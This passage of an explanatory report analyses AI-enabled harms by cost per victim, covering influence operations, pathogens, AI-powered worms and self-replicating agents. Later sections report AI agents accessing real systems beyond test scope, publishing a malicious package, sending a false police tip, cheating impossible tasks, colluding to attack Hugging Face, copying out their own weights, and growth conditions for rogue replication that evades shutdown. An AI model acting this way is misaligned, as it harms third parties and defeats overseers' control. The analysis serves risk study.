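Most of these operations reached few people directly. The campaigns in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) got little or no visible engagement. Videos from the operation against Japan's prime minister had at most four views each when OpenAI checked. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake think tank with a website full of copied academic articles. The think tank's social media posts typically got few views, although related Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

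The best evidence on what limits reach comes from the Rybar network. One user had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and six accounts each posted one. The most popular tweet got more than 150,000 views from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular got 57 views from an account with 827. The tweets cost the same to write, so the writing cost per view was over 2,600 times higher for the least popular one. OpenAI concluded that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI.

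The operations that spread furthest relied on people with access to an audience. In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* exposed a Russian-run research centre in Latin America. The company rated it Category Five, the first operation it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). An Iranian operation in the same report placed almost 100 articles under false names. The Russian centre employed local researchers who apparently didn't know whom they were working for and seem to have written much of its published material themselves, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The operators used ChatGPT mainly for reports to a superior, so cheap text probably wasn't why this operation succeeded.

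OpenAI sees only operations that use its models and get caught, so its cases may leave out the most skilful ones. The scale also measures how far material spreads, which is weak evidence of how many people it convinced. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale works poorly for operations that build relationships or join communities without seeking a wide audience. A swarm that spent a year gaining the trust of one small group could persuade many of its members and still be in Category One. Low ratings are good evidence that mass posting has mostly failed to reach people, but weaker evidence about swarms.

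### When the target is one person

Reaching people is usually expensive, but harassment is an exception, because an operator who wants to frighten a dissident can reply to the dissident's posts or send messages directly, without needing followers. If a campaign sends each target 1,000 abusive messages, writing them costs $440 by hand and $10 with AI at Musser's prices, so AI lowers the writing cost per victim by 98%.

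The Chinese user whose activity OpenAI described in February wrote status reports about campaigns against dissidents. The campaigns included spreading a fake obituary for one dissident, Jie Lijian, and filing thousands of false complaints against another, Hui Bo, to get his X account restricted. OpenAI found that X had restricted the account but couldn't confirm that the complaints were the cause. According to one status report, 300 people worked on influence operations in a single province, so the work was still expensive. Savings from AI could let the same staff target more critics, or let a government with fewer staff start similar campaigns.

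An operation with a low rating on the Breakout Scale can still harm these victims, because the messages harm them even if nobody else reads them. If the messages drive a critic out of public life, other people also lose a source of information.

### When changed minds change an outcome

Elections don't fit a measure of cost per additional victim, because the harm doesn't grow steadily with the number of people persuaded. In a hypothetical election with 5 million voters, an operator has to gain 20,000 votes to change the winner. If each vote costs $74, the total is about $1.5 million, or 30 cents for each of the 5 million voters who end up with a different government. If the operator gains only 19,000 votes, the winner stays the same. Almost all the harm comes from the last few votes, and the operator can't know in advance how many votes will be enough.

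The example favors the operator because it counts a change of opinion on one policy as a vote and leaves out any persuasion by the other side. The main obstacle may also be a shortage of willing listeners rather than money. If all 5 million voters saw the ad that offered $1 and responded as people did in Chen and colleagues' test, about 44,000 would talk to the chatbot and about 2,200 would change their minds, far short of 20,000 votes.

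### Chatbots that already have an audience

But some chatbots don't need to advertise, because users start the conversations themselves. Over a billion people now use AI, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics. Someone who controlled such a chatbot and made it argue for one side would pay only the 5 cents per conversation for running the model. With the same 5-point effect, that comes to $1 per persuaded voter instead of $74. If one in ten of the 5 million voters had such a conversation, about 25,000 would change their minds, enough to change the result.

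Chen and colleagues (2026) warn that malicious actors could gain control of AI systems that people rely on for political information. Gaining control would be the hard part, since it might take a hack, a corrupt insider, government pressure or a decision by the company's owners, and few people could arrange any of these. Journalists and researchers use the same chatbots as everyone else and could notice a strong bias. A weaker bias would be harder to detect but would presumably change fewer minds. This threat therefore has a very high fixed cost and a very low marginal cost, unlike an ordinary influence operation, which people can start cheaply but must pay to extend to each new listener.

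Propagandists who can't control a chatbot may try to influence its training data. Schroeder and colleagues point to the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. The network appears to be aimed mainly at the software that collects text for training language models. The low price of text matters again here, because this software collects whatever it finds and propagandists don't have to pay to reach it. It is uncertain how much such material changes chatbots' answers, and developers can filter it out of the training data.

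A ranking that treats all AI propaganda as one threat would miss these differences. Making posts cheaper has so far added little reach, while a hidden bias in a popular chatbot could affect an election without any more posts. OpenAI's safety framework no longer tracks persuasion as a risk, but tests of the company's chatbot for political bias would be more relevant to the danger of hidden bias than counts of the fake accounts it has banned.

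## Pathogens and computer worms, which spread at no further cost

Once a contagious disease or a computer worm is spreading, the attacker's marginal cost per additional victim is zero. Infected people pass the disease on, and a worm copies itself from one machine to the next without anyone's help, whereas a fraudster, hacker or propagandist has to reach each new victim. The attacker's only expense is making and releasing the pathogen or worm, so the risk depends on how many people can pay that fixed cost, how often they succeed, and how far the harm then spreads.

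### The arithmetic of contagion

Epidemiologists measure spread with the reproduction number, R, which is the number of people each infected person infects on average. If R is 0.9, one case causes 0.9 others, those cause 0.81, and so on. Counting the first case, the total is

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10

If each person the attacker infects directly starts an outbreak that dies out after ten cases, the marginal cost isn't quite zero. To double the number of victims, the attacker would have to infect twice as many people directly, so each additional victim costs a tenth of what it costs to infect one person directly.

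If R is above 1, the sum has no limit, and the outbreak slows only when infected people start to run out of others to infect. The simplest model assumes that nobody is immune at the start, that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, and that nobody changes their behaviour. The share of the population that eventually catches the disease, z, then satisfies

z = 1 − e^(−R × z)

where e is about 2.718. For an R of 1.5, z comes to 0.58, or 58% of the population.

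| R | Total cases in a city of 1 million, starting from one |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 176,000, if the outbreak takes hold |
| 1.5 | 583,000, if the outbreak takes hold |
| 2 | 797,000, if the outbreak takes hold |

Raising R from 0.9 to 1.1 multiplies the number of cases by more than 17,000 at no further cost to the attacker. The same threshold can help defenders. If vaccination, isolation and caution prevent 40% of infections, an R of 1.5 falls to 0.9. Real populations respond in these ways, so the 58% is not a forecast.

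An outbreak can also die out by chance, because the first person may infect nobody. If each person infects others at random, 1.5 on average, an outbreak that starts from one case dies out about 42% of the time. In many real diseases, a few people cause most of the infections, so more outbreaks die out early.

### Weapons that do not spread

Chemical weapons have no reproduction number. Victims of a nerve agent don't pass it on, so an attacker who wants twice as many victims needs more of it or a better way of spreading it. The same applies to biological agents that hardly ever pass between people, such as anthrax. The marginal cost of these weapons may be low, but the attacker has to pay it for each additional victim.

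A much-quoted estimate from 1969 puts the cost of attacking civilians at about $2,000 per square kilometre with conventional weapons, $800 with nuclear weapons, $600 with nerve gas and $1 with biological weapons. Writers usually attribute these figures to experts who addressed a United Nations panel, but the figures tend to circulate without the calculation behind them, and their origin is uncertain. In a United Nations report on chemical and biological weapons published the same year, experts concluded that such weapons were not a cheap substitute for other kinds, though they worried that even a developing country could acquire an arsenal.

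The $1 figure applies only to a state that already has a working weapon and the means to deliver it. A group that spent $10 million on a weapon and used it on 100 square kilometres would have paid $100,000 per square kilometre, plus the $1. The estimate also leaves out failed attempts, weather, medical treatment and population density. A cost per square kilometre means little for a contagious disease, which spreads beyond the area attacked.

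### What Aum Shinrikyo got for its money

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo tried to make both chemical and biological weapons. On 20 March 1995, its members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. By a commonly quoted estimate, the sect's chemical programme cost about $30 million. If that is right, and we count only the subway attack, Aum spent about $2.3 million for each death and $5,500 for each person injured. These are average costs. A second attack would have cost much less, but Aum would still have needed more sarin and more people willing to release it.

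Aum's biological programme failed. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* calls the sect a key data point for judging the risk of bioterrorism because there are so few cases to study. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led a study of the sect, thought chemical weapons were more accessible because a trained person can follow a recipe. He said at the study's launch that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

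*Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* describes spreading an agent over many people as a major hurdle, separate from laboratory skill, and suggests that cults may be especially bad at this kind of work. Sound scientific judgement is rare in a paranoid and sometimes violent group. Aum eventually succeeded with sarin after much bungling, and Danzig's study credits its persistence, according to Fox News' *Study*. Terrorists need time for trial and error, and each error risks exposing them.

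One sect in the 1990s is weak evidence about what other groups could do now, but it shows that a wealthy group can pay most of the fixed cost and still have a low chance of success. AI could raise that chance by giving good advice to people who have no expert to ask, so that they make fewer errors.

### Whether language models help beginners in a laboratory

Beginners with access to language models do far better on written biology problems. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments on eight sets of problems. Some used several models from 2025, and others had only the internet. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate, with a plausible range of 2.6 to 6.9. They also beat experts on three of the four sets that allowed a comparison, though the experts had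 at most 30 minutes per question. The models often scored higher alone than with a beginner, so the beginners were not using them as effectively as possible. Almost 90% of participants had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

Laboratory work gave a very different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind so far, with 153 beginners, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a laboratory on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a virus that isn't known to cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the leading models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The staff who judged the results didn't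 know which group each sample came from.

Four people with models (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) without. The models may have helped with parts of the work. With models, 69% of people grew human cells to the required standard, compared with 55% without, and for almost every intermediate step, more people reached it with models than without. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.6.

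The trial could easily have missed a real effect because so few people finished. If models had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the difference. It also tested only part of the fixed cost, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so participants never had to carry a project through from start to finish. On the other hand, participants could get help only during study hours, and the models are now well over a year old.

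Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits the idea that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the kind people pick up by watching and practising. A later analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), casts some doubt on that explanation. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, with colleagues from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks for one task. That task began with choosing DNA pieces, which participants could do entirely on a computer.

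Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of them as choosing correctly. But many had requested several pieces, and the notebooks showed that only 33 used the right ones in their last attempt. Of those, 29 also used the right method, and 12 of the 29 succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore 41%, not the 21% that the original count implied. Many of the others had failed because they lacked information that a better model could have given them.

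If all 60 had made the right choices and 41% had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose well may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and answer badly written questions better. Repeating the trial with current models would be much more informative than arguing further about the old one.

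Another SecureBio team, which also includes Mak, goes further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that inexperience is a weak defence because the simplest route to misusing biology requires only basic laboratory skills. In the trial, more than half of the beginners without models learned to grow cells, which gives this argument some support, but hardly anyone finished all three core tasks, which gives some support to Danzig.

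### What a marginal cost of zero can and cannot say about biological risk

Suppose a group needs $10 million to attempt a biological attack, has a 1% chance of starting an outbreak, and would infect a million people if it succeeded. Now suppose AI halves the cost and doubles the chance of success, and that 20 groups can afford to try at the lower cost, up from 5. These numbers are invented.

| | Without AI | With AI |
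|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost per attempt | $10 million | $5 million |
| Chance of success | 1% | 2% |
| Expected victims per attempt | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Fixed cost per expected victim | $1,000 | $250 |
| Marginal cost per additional victim | $0 | $0 |
| Expected victims if every group tries once | 50,000 | 400,000 |

Expected harm rises eightfold while marginal cost stays the same, so someone who looked only at marginal cost would conclude that AI had made no difference.

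When the marginal cost is zero, the attacker's budget doesn't limit the number of victims. Defenders also can't do what banks do against fraud, which is to make each theft more expensive to collect. Against a contagious disease, they have to make the first release harder or less likely to succeed, or reduce R (the average number of people each case infects) afterwards. Many AI developers try to make the first release harder by setting capability thresholds for biology.

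But marginal cost doesn't distinguish a dangerous pathogen from a harmless one, since the common cold also spreads at no cost. It also doesn't measure how likely an attack is, and for that we have little except forecasts. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people about the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does at least $1 trillion in damage. Thirty were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, and 47 were experts in biosecurity or virology. Their median answer was 0.3%. "Human-caused" here includes laboratory accidents, so the chance of a deliberate attack must be lower.

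The same people had expected 27% of the beginners with models to finish the core tasks in Hong and colleagues' trial. After they learned that only 5.2% had, their median forecast for an outbreak fell to 0.2%. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a new trial in which models raised the success rate from 5% to 25%, the forecast rose to 0.7%. They evidently thought that a fivefold gain in laboratory success would raise the risk less than fivefold, which is reasonable if an attack also requires materials, a way to release the agent and someone who wants to do it.

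An outbreak that killed exactly 100,000 people would add 200 expected deaths a year at a probability of 0.2%, and 700 at 0.7%. One that killed 10 million would add a hundred times as many at the same probabilities, so the expected toll depends heavily on how bad the worst outbreaks could be. Forecasts of probabilities this small are also very hard to check, and the forecasters disagreed widely. In the first survey, a quarter put the chance at 0.005% or less, and another quarter at 1% or more.

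### WannaCry and NotPetya

Computer worms offer better evidence, because people have released many of them. In 2017 the WannaCry worm locked the files on hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. NotPetya followed in June and affected tens of thousands of systems in more than 65 countries, according to SecurityWeek's *NotPetya Attack Costs Big Companies Millions*. The White House estimated NotPetya's total damage at $10 billion.

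NotPetya looked like ransomware, but the companies it hit had no way to recover their files by paying, as CFR's *Year in Review* explains. Calculations of profit per victim therefore don't apply to it. Ukraine, the United States and Britain attributed the attack to Russia, and 80% of the affected systems were Ukrainian, according to CCDCOE's *NotPetya (2017)*. The malware first spread through an update to accounting software that many Ukrainian businesses used.

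If Ukraine was the target, much of the damage fell on companies the attackers had no particular reason to harm. Six large foreign businesses, including the drug maker Merck and the shipping company Maersk, lost a combined $2.3 billion or so. An attacker who has to spend money or effort on each victim has a reason to leave out those who bring no benefit, but with a worm, leaving them out takes extra work that a careless or indifferent attacker won't do.

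Both worms were also limited to the few software flaws their makers had programmed them to exploit. A patch for the flaw they both exploited had been available for months before either worm appeared. Once enough people install such a patch, each infected machine has fewer others to infect, and R falls below 1.

### Worms that use AI

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm and tested it on an isolated network. The worm uses a language model to analyze each machine and devise an attack suited to it. It runs the model on computers it has already taken over, so the researchers put the attacker's marginal cost per new infection at zero.

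In 15 week-long tests on a network of 33 machines with common weaknesses, the worm gained control of 23 machines on average and copied itself to 20 of them. It also used published warnings to exploit three flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended. Patching one flaw would close one route into a machine, but the worm could look for another.

The claim of zero cost is fair for the computing, but older worms already spread for almost nothing, as Guan and colleagues acknowledge. AI increases the number of machines that the worm can infect. In epidemic terms, it makes more of the population susceptible and so raises R. A criminal who used such a worm for ransom would still have to negotiate with victims and launder the money, and those costs would grow with the number of victims who paid.

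The test also gives little evidence of how far such a worm would spread outside a laboratory. The researchers placed weaknesses on every machine, and for safety they gave the worm no way to hide. Some of the machines had the powerful graphics chips needed to run the model, which most home devices lack.

That last limit may not hold for long. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic on cheap household devices such as television boxes. A small model got itself running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. In simplified tests, the open model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could carry out the whole process of copying themselves. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to do the same by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and think worms built on them may be possible soon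 afterwards.

For now, such a worm would be very slow. In one of the experiments, 15 television boxes together ran a mid-sized model at 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second, according to *AI蠕虫带来网络安全新挑战* (张, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily. At that speed, a 1,000-token plan would take about 43 minutes to write. Wang Liejun, a security expert at the Chinese company Qi'anxin, told the newspaper that such worms can barely spread at present and don't yet need to be treated as a serious threat, but that the long-term worry is justified.

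A worm, like a disease, has to spread faster than people can get rid of it. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to take days to double. Suppose each infected device infects another every four days on average. If owners and internet providers take three days to clean up each device, it infects an average of 0.75 others (R = 0.75), and one infection leads to about four in all. If they take six days, R is 1.5, and the worm could reach about 58% of the devices it can infect. Internet providers would have a good chance of noticing, since the worm has to move a model of several gigabytes between devices that rarely communicate. But many cheap devices never receive updates, and their owners may not know they are infected.

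AI also lowers the fixed cost of releasing a worm. Every model that completed the process in the experiments behind *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) is publicly available, and the researchers think that people with few resources may soon be able to release such worms. They consider AI agents that copy themselves on their own initiative a separate danger that faces additional barriers, since current systems may have no lasting motive to do so. When a person releases a worm, that person supplies the motive and has to succeed only once.

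## Autonomous agents and the cost of running more copies

A person who starts a scam or releases a worm chooses to do harm. An autonomous agent can also do harm that nobody chose, so there may be no attacker whose decisions depend on the marginal cost per victim. This varies with whether a criminal directs the agent, the agent pursues its own aims, or it does harm by mistake during legitimate work.

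| Case | Who weighs cost against gain | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal directs the agent | The criminal | Profit per victim, defences, collecting the money |
| The agent pursues its own aims | No human attacker | Computing power, accounts, shutdown |
| The agent makes a mistake | Nobody | Amount of use, failure rate |

In the first case, the economics of fraud and hacking apply unchanged. If a copy of an agent costs $2 an hour to run and finds a victim worth $300 every 100 hours, the criminal makes $100 per victim and has a reason to start more copies. That reason disappears when the copies begin to compete for the same victims or money mules.

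### When one copy can pay for the next

An agent that escaped its developer's control would still need computers to run on. In 2024, METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described a threat it called "rogue replication", in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a 2026 risk report, defines self-replication as an agent installing a complete working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. The copy must include the model's weights (the numbers that store what it learned in training) and the software that runs it.

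If the agent rents its computers, each copy must earn more than it costs to run. It must also earn enough to pay for another copy before somebody shuts it down. The average number of new copies that each copy can pay for is

R = (e − c) × T ÷ s

where e is what a copy earns in a day, c is what it costs to run for a day, T is the number of days it runs before shutdown, and s is the cost of starting a new copy. As with a disease, the population grows only if R is above 1.

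*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* gives a rental price of $1 to $2 an hour for the single chip that a small model needs. At $1.50 an hour, a copy costs $36 a day. Suppose it earns $40 a day, and that a new account under a false identity costs $80, about what scam workers told Gressel and colleagues they paid for a profile. The copy then needs 20 days to pay for another. If the computing provider closes accounts after 10 days on average, R, the number of new copies each copy pays for, is 0.5 and the agents die out. If it takes 30 days, R is 1.5 and they multiply. Raising earnings to $60 a day would have a larger effect, bringing R to 3 even if each account lasted only 10 days.

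An agent would probably struggle to keep such a wide margin through honest work. Anyone can rent the same chip and run the same public model, so competition should push the price of its work down towards the cost of the computing. Fraud might earn more, but the agent would then have the same trouble as any scammer in reaching people and collecting the money. As the copies multiplied, they would also compete with one another, which would lower e until growth stopped.

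An agent that breaks into other people's computers doesn't need to earn money for rent, because the owners pay for the machines. Renting 1,000 machines of this kind would cost $24,000 to $48,000 a day, so some owners would notice that someone else was using theirs. Growth would then depend on whether the agent could find new machines faster than owners removed it from the old ones.

### Tests of self-replication

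AISI's RepliBench (2025) split replication into four abilities: obtaining resources, copying a model's weights from where they are stored, installing them on new computers, and persisting there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of 20 task groups when it had ten tries at each task. A model with only a 7% chance of success on each try would score that high. RepliBench tested the abilities separately, and an agent that managed each of the four 60% of the time would complete the whole sequence only 13% of the time if the steps were independent.

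By May 2026, Palisade Research had tested the whole process, from breaking into a server to starting a working copy there. Qwen3.6-27B, a public model that runs on one chip, succeeded in 33% of the runs in which it didn't refuse. Claude Opus 4.6 installed a copy of another public model in 81% of such runs, compared with 6% for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released nine months earlier. In a longer test, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from Canada to the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with each new copy launching the next attack without human help.

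Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make. Even if the average were three hours, allowing for failures, one copy could become 256 in a day and more than 65,000 in two days, provided it never ran short of suitable machines. In practice it would run short quickly, because few servers on the internet have the necessary chips. The researchers think that finding ones the agent can break into is probably the main bottleneck. Their own targets each had a simple flaw and no extra defences, and the agent didn't have to search for them.

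However, shutdown might be slow. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. Large transfers of model files and heavy use of chips could reveal an agent sooner, but both are routine at companies that work with AI.

These tests measured what the models could do when told to. Evidence about whether an agent would copy itself unprompted is weaker. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues found in 2024 that Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials after being trained on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, the rate was 0.5%. This is good evidence that a model can acquire a motive to copy itself, but not that ordinary models have one. AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations, although models' scores on its self-replication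 tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

### Agents that use their developer's computers

An AI company already runs the agents inside it, so such an agent doesn't need to rent or steal computers. If it can start extra copies without permission, or divert existing ones to a different purpose, the company pays for them. Its growth then depends only on whether anyone notices.

For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR assessed agents at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments" but could not make these robust against shutdown. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* suggests that an agent might start one because companies train models to be very aggressive about convincing people that they have solved a problem, and more computing power can help with that. An agent could therefore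 seek resources without having its own survival as a goal.

This blurs the boundary between an agent with its own aims and one that makes a mistake. An agent that cheats on a test is still trying to complete its developer's task, but it may do things it has recognised as outside that task. The developer didn't choose the harm, but it isn't quite an accident either.

### Use multiplied by failure rate

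When an agent harms someone by mistake, nobody pays for the additional victim. The user pays for an email, a piece of code or some research, and the harm is a by-product. The useful calculation is

harms per day = uses per day × share of uses that cause harm

If people use a system a billion times a day and one use in ten million causes harm, it causes harm 100 times a day. A system with the same failure rate and a million uses a day would cause harm once every ten days. Lower prices increase use. If cheaper models tripled the number of uses, developers would have to cut the failure rate to a third to keep the number of harms the same.

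Failure rates this low are hard to estimate, as Anthropic's searches of its own records illustrate. In 2026 the company looked for cases where its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The first search covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents across six runs, according to Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of about 481 million records, which turned up a fourth incident and nothing else as severe. Anthropic had already found that incident in August, and it came from a batch that the first search had missed.

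The rate was much higher in a separate test by AISI. Claude Mythos 5 acted outside the test's scope, affecting real people and organisations, in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

| Set of records | Harmful cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 43 runs of AISI's hacking test | 9 runs | About 1 in 5 |
| 141,006 runs with possible internet access | 6 runs | About 1 in 23,500 |
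| 481 million records of many kinds | 4 incidents | About 1 in 120 million |

The models were not 25 million times more dangerous in one setting than in the other, since the definitions of a harmful case differ and the model probably had no opportunity to harm anyone in many of the 481 million records. AISI, by contrast, had given the model a hacking task, deliberately enabled internet access and switched off the safeguards against cyber misuse that Anthropic uses in its general releases.

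An average over all uses can therefore hide most of the danger. Suppose that 10,000 of the billion daily uses failed one time in five, and the rest failed one time in ten million. The 10,000 risky uses would cause 2,000 harms a day, 20 times as many as the rest combined. A developer could prevent most of the harm by restricting those few uses, far more than by making a small improvement across the whole system.

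### What the mistakes did to people

Harm per failure varies as much as the failure rate. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude ran commands on a real server, submitted a sensitive form, or accessed data that should have required permission or payment. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and considers them much less severe than the break-ins during security tests.

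Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip through a web form for unsolved murders. The model was generating and carrying out sample tasks on randomly chosen webpages at the time. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably misled nobody, but a more believable one could have wasted detectives' time or drawn suspicion to an innocent person. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Such delays also mean a developer's count of harmful failures may be well out of date.

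The earlier break-ins were worse. In the most serious one, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data, according to Fortune (2026). The company happened to have the same name as the fictional target. This was the only incident in which a model kept attacking after it had apparent evidence that the system was real. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where developers download code. A single mistake like this could have harmed many people, so counting failures doesn't measure how many people were harmed.

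### Why copies fail together

The 100 harms a day is an average. If copies fail independently, the count on most days will be close to that. But copies of one model share the same weights, and often the same instructions and tools, so whatever makes one copy fail may make many fail at once.

The effect can be large even when the link between copies is weak. Let N be the number of copies, p the chance that each one fails on a given day, and ρ the correlation between the failures of any two copies, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical day is from the average, is

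√[N × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)]

If a million copies each have a one-in-10,000 chance of failing on a given day, an average of 100 fail each day. If the copies are independent, the standard deviation is 10, so almost every day has between 70 and 130 failures. A correlation of 0.001 raises the standard deviation to 316. Many days would then have few failures, and a small number would have several hundred or more. At a correlation of 1, all million copies would fail on the same day, about once every 27 years on average.

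Expected harm is the same in all three cases if each failure does a fixed amount of damage, but that amount may not be fixed. A hospital or bank that can correct a few errors a day can't necessarily correct thousands at once. A long record without incidents is also less reassuring for a million copies of one model than for a million separate systems, because the copies may not have met the situation that makes them fail.

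In Lohn's analysis of cyberattacks, similarity between agents helps the defender, since a defence that stops one copy may stop them all. When agents make mistakes, similarity spreads the damage but also makes repair easier, because a company that hosts a model can change every copy at once. Anthropic, for example, suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding unintended actions. Nobody can change every copy of a public model that people have already downloaded.

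The shared flaw can also be outside the model. All four break-ins that Anthropic assessed happened in tests that one outside partner had built. A setup error had connected the models to the internet, although their instructions said they had no access. Using several different models would not have fixed that error.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The largest known case of agents failing together happened at OpenAI in July 2026. The company started tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking tests and was supposed to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

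Many of the agents had the same reason to cheat. Their tasks were impossible because the flaw they were supposed to exploit could not be exploited. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 were 22% of all the tasks but 93% of the ones that agents discussed with each other. Most of the agents involved also ran on the same internal model. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary for the research organisation Redwood Research, attributes only about 5% of the activity to a second model.

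The behaviour then spread from agent to agent, and more than 50 had joined within a few hours of the first message. One agent became a coordinator, and 9 of 30 agents that METR sampled at random had received assignments traceable to it. The group grew without copying itself or earning money, since OpenAI kept launching agents and paying for them. The growth condition for self-sustaining agents does not account for this case, because it assumes that a group of agents must find its own computing power.

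The attack was serious for Hugging Face but far from a catastrophe. OpenAI says the agents ran code on dozens of the platform's servers, took full control of one, and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. They also got into an application on another company's cloud platform and into part of OpenAI's own research network. Hundreds of agents therefore harmed only a handful of organisations. But many developers download models from Hugging Face, so someone who wanted to spread malicious software could have used similar access to reach far more victims.

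A criminal comparing cost with gain would probably have stopped early. Most of the agents had already got the answer to their task by cheating, but they kept going because they expected the scoring software to check how they had got it. It didn't, so days of work did not raise their scores. The agents that drove the attack used exceptionally large amounts of computing. METR alone used about $400,000 of free model access to investigate the attack afterwards.

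Raising the cost per victim can put a fraudster out of business, but it would not have deterred these agents, which were not taking cost into account. Limiting how much computing each agent could use might have stopped them, as might letting them report, without penalty, that a task was impossible. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

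### When the harm would fall on everyone

The most extreme version of these cases is a loss of human control, in which people could no longer correct or shut down AI systems that had gained a great deal of power. The cost per victim has almost no meaning for such an event, because nobody would be choosing whether to add one more victim. Suppose agents needed $8 billion worth of computing to reach that position. Dividing by 8 billion people gives $1 per person, but the agents would not have saved $4 billion if the population had been half as large.

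The cost per copy still matters because it affects how likely the event is. If each copy independently had a one-in-ten-million chance per year of starting an uncontrollable chain of events, 100,000 copies would carry a risk of about 1% a year, and ten million copies a risk of 63%. But if the danger came from a flaw that all the copies shared, adding copies would hardly change the chance that the flaw existed. If there were a 1% chance that training had given a model a dangerous aim, that chance would be the same for a thousand copies as for a million, though the million would be harder to stop.

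Running costs provide some protection for now. At $1 to $2 an hour each, a million copies of even a small model cost $24 million to $48 million a day, and somebody has to supply the chips. Falling prices will weaken that protection, and it doesn't apply to agents whose developer pays the bill. For those agents, T, the time before shutdown, matters most in the growth condition. On 10 July, one of OpenAI's agents found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them with the others, but the company didn't connect its agents to the attack until 20 July. Repeating METR's assessment with each new generation of models and measuring how long an unauthorised deployment could last would reveal more about this risk than any estimate of the cost per victim.

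## How AI developers and laws rank risks by severity

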